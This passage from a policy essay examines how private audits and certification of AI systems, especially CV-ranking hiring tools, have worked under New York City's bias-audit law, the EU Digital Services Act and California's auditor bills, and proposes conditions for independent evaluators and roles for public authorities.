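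Many of the audits were also weak evidence. Three-quarters of the reports used data from real applicants, but 16% used test data. In one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, so the results gave no information about the tool. Real data could come from several employers, and readers often could not tell how much, if any, came from the employer that published the audit.

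Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. For example, suppose the CV ranker selects 400 of 1,000 men and 108 of 300 women. The selection rates are 40% for men and 36% for women, a ratio of 0.90. But the platform has no record of sex for another 100 applicants. If all 100 were women and none was selected, the women's rate would be 108/400, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.68. If all of them were selected instead, the women's rate would be 208/400, or 52%, and the ratio would be 1.30.

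Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave the number of missing records. Under the worst-case assumption for each group, they found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that applicants whose group was unknown had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28%, which is still far too high for readers to take the published ratios at face value.

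The published audits are probably also more favourable than the unpublished ones, because rejected applicants can use a low ratio in a lawsuit. *Null Compliance* cites interviews in which auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The paper puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, and losing a discrimination case can cost much more.

Fines also don't deter violations if the city doesn't look for them. The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations,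 whereas the city agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. A review of 32 companies is too small to estimate a violation rate for the whole city.

The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The agency had relied on complaints, but people rarely complain about a tool they don't know about. It has promised improvements.

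A supporter of certification could reasonably blame the design of New York City's law, which set no pass mark and created no public register. A private scheme can have both, but employers could stay out of it far more easily than they can avoid a law with fines.

### Audits of the largest platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act also relies on private auditors, but backs them with a stronger regulator. Very large online platforms and search engines must choose and pay an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply. The auditor's report goes to the European Commission, which can investigate and fine the company.

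In the first year, the auditors gave 18 of 19 platforms a negative overall result, according to KPMG, which carried out some of the audits. But a platform can fail overall by falling short on a few duties, and the auditors were much gentler on the most important ones.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) examines what all 19 audit reports concluded about systemic risks, such as threats to elections or public health. Three large accounting firms wrote 17 of them. Most of the auditors checked whether platforms had documented their risk assessments, not whether the assessments were any good. When platforms lacked a rule for deciding which new features needed a risk assessment before launch, auditors recommended clearer policies but did not say which launches should have been assessed.

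Only one platform, X, received negative opinions on its handling of systemic risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had not properly examined how its recommendations and advertising contributed to such risks. X also said that it had assessed risks related to its use of data, but it never gave FTI the assessment. FTI could not obtain the document itself, so it could only record that it was missing.

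X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on these risks, citing the Commission's continuing investigation. It then hired a different auditor, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. In the first year, auditors had also given no opinion on four other platforms for the same reason. An industry group to which most of the auditors belong advises them to withhold conclusions in such cases, since the Commission may have evidence they haven't seen. Albert thinks auditors also fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them.

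X replaced its harshest critic with an audit firm whose industry group had already advised silence, and nothing in the DSA prevented this. The law allows platforms to change auditors, though, and some EU rules for other audits require it. Albert also had time for only a quick look at the second year's reports. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, based on the Commission's own findings.

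Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared how auditors had checked the same duties at different platforms:

| Duty | YouTube (auditor: EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after a change | Checked that the option existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the option worked throughout the period |
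| Protect minors, including from advertising based on profiling | Stated that the platform identified minors "with reasonable accuracy", but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users stated | Gave no opinion on the general duty because of a Commission investigation |

TikTok got negative conclusions where its auditor admitted that the evidence was incomplete, while the other platforms got positive ones from auditors who published no better evidence. If this pattern is common, it discourages auditors from admitting the limits of their tests. A certifier that reports a wide confidence interval for the CV ranker could make the platform look worse than a rival whose certifier wrote only "validated".

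The comparison covers only the public versions of four first-year reports, and the confidential parts may contain the missing figures. Solarova and colleagues also favour a particular remedy, with good reason. They want auditors to create simulated users and watch what the platform shows them. In earlier research they cite, TikTok explained 34% of the videos it recommended to certain accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything, so an auditor who relied on the platform's explanations would have been misled.

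DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) likewise criticises auditors for their apparent reluctance to interpret the law. The main lesson for certification seems to be that private auditors can check a precise duty, such as a duty to provide an option, and will report failures, but tend to let the platform decide what a vague duty means. A public authority that wants strict audits therefore has to define what counts as a failure.

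### Are the standards ready?

The dispute over California's two laws on AI auditors was partly about timing. BSA (2026), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and the hiring-software supplier Workday, opposed SB 813 in August. It objected that the state would designate expert auditors before deciding which uses of AI need an audit or what the audit should examine. The bill also set no minimum experience or accreditation for auditors. BSA feared that voluntary audits would become compulsory in practice, because courts could consider them and companies would want them for protection.

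The California Chamber of Commerce had made a similar case against AB 1405, the bill to register auditors. At a hearing in July 2025, the Chamber's representative said that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust", according to a machine-written summary, Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025).

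The Transparency Coalition replied at the same hearing that business could not work without audited financial statements and that AI needs the same kind of public confidence. It called the register a good first step. Deb (2026), on behalf of the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network, supported both bills. Under the version of SB 813 that Deb praised in June, the state would set goals such as safety and privacy, and accredited experts would verify whether AI systems met them.

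In August, legislators removed the state's role in writing standards, so the law that passed lacks an important part of what Deb supported. BSA welcomed the removal, though it also complained that the bill left too much undefined. The two views are compatible if international bodies such as ISO write the standards instead, as BSA wants. But nobody knows when those standards will be detailed enough to determine whether a ranker passes.

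The objection has grounds beyond self-interest. The UK government supports outside assessment of AI, yet DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists quality, skills and access to information among the market's main challenges. New York City's audits illustrate the quality problem. The law requires each group's rate to be divided by the highest group's rate, so no ratio should be above 1. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to include when finding the highest rate.

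The same example also supports the other side, because researchers could identify the ambiguity from audits that employers had published, and the city could fix it with a sentence or two. If California waited for complete standards, it would learn about such problems later. BSA would prefer that companies assess the impact of their own systems, but a company that calculates its own ratios needs the same definitions, and nobody outside would notice if it chose a convenient one.

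Certification is ready for some criteria but not others. A certifier can already measure the CV ranker's selection rates and check that notices arrive. It can't yet reliably certify that the ranker benefits society, and claims about what a general-purpose model will never do are even harder to certify. A state could start by recognising auditors for the measurable criteria and add other criteria as the methods improve.

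### Conditions for an assessment worth having

CDT, the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns of three ways in which a system of outside assessment could fail: it could miss the most consequential causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than people. Each warning suggests a condition that an assessment of the CV ranker should meet:

- It should cover the whole hiring process, including how far down the list recruiters read, because a fair score does not help an applicant whose CV nobody opens.
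- It should cover the harms that applicants actually face, such as penalties for age or a career break, and not only the groups that a law happens to name.
- It should give applicants something they can use, such as published results and a way to challenge a score, even if the platform would rather show only a seal.

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* set out terms for outside evaluators working inside leading AI companies. More than 100 people signed it. It says the assessed company should not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that payment must not depend on the findings. It also calls for companies to use several evaluators with different expertise and let them say where they disagree, and for evaluators to disclose their methods and how much access they had.

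A certifier of hiring software could adopt nearly all of these conditions. They would have exposed the gaps in several of the audits described above, because readers could have seen what the auditor was unable to check. But the company could still choose its evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators, so that they depend less on the companies they assess.

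### Who should do what

Only a public authority can force a company to hand over evidence, and a legislature must first grant it that power. *Null Compliance* notes that New York City's law gave its agency no power to investigate on its own initiative or to demand documents, which helps explain why the agency missed so much. Only public bodies can fine a platform or ban a product, including when the company never wanted a certificate.

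A public authority should also decide how much risk is acceptable. For example, a rule could require women's selection rate to be at least 80% of men's, or at least 90%. Statistics can show how many applicants a test would need under each threshold, but not how much disadvantage women should have to accept. Jobseekers can vote for the legislators who make that decision, but they have no say over a private scheme owner.

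Private certifiers are better placed than public regulators to do frequent, specialised testing. A certifier that works only on hiring software can build up a set of test CVs, learn what mistakes ranking systems usually make and examine each new version before release. It can work in several countries and revise its methods without waiting for a legislature. It can also reward suppliers that go beyond the legal minimum, for example by explaining scores well when the law requires only a notice.

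*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) puts certification last, after law, standards, assessment procedures and measuring tools. For the CV ranker, the law might forbid unfair selection, a standard would define the selection ratio, a procedure would say how to draw the sample, and software would calculate the ratio. The certifier would then apply them all. If the standard leaves open which groups to compare, as New York City's rules apparently did, the certifier can't fully fix that gap.

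Public authorities and certifiers need each other most to check companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach to the most advanced AI, in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and government bodies verify the companies' claims. Few governments have enough specialists to check every hiring tool this way. Certifiers could do the routine tests, while the public authority repeats a random sample of them and investigates suppliers that have no certificate.

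For this to work, certifiers would have to send the authority their refusals as well as their certificates. If a platform replaced a strict certifier with a lenient one, as X appears to have done with its auditors, the authority would already have the first certifier's report and could demand the evidence the platform had withheld.
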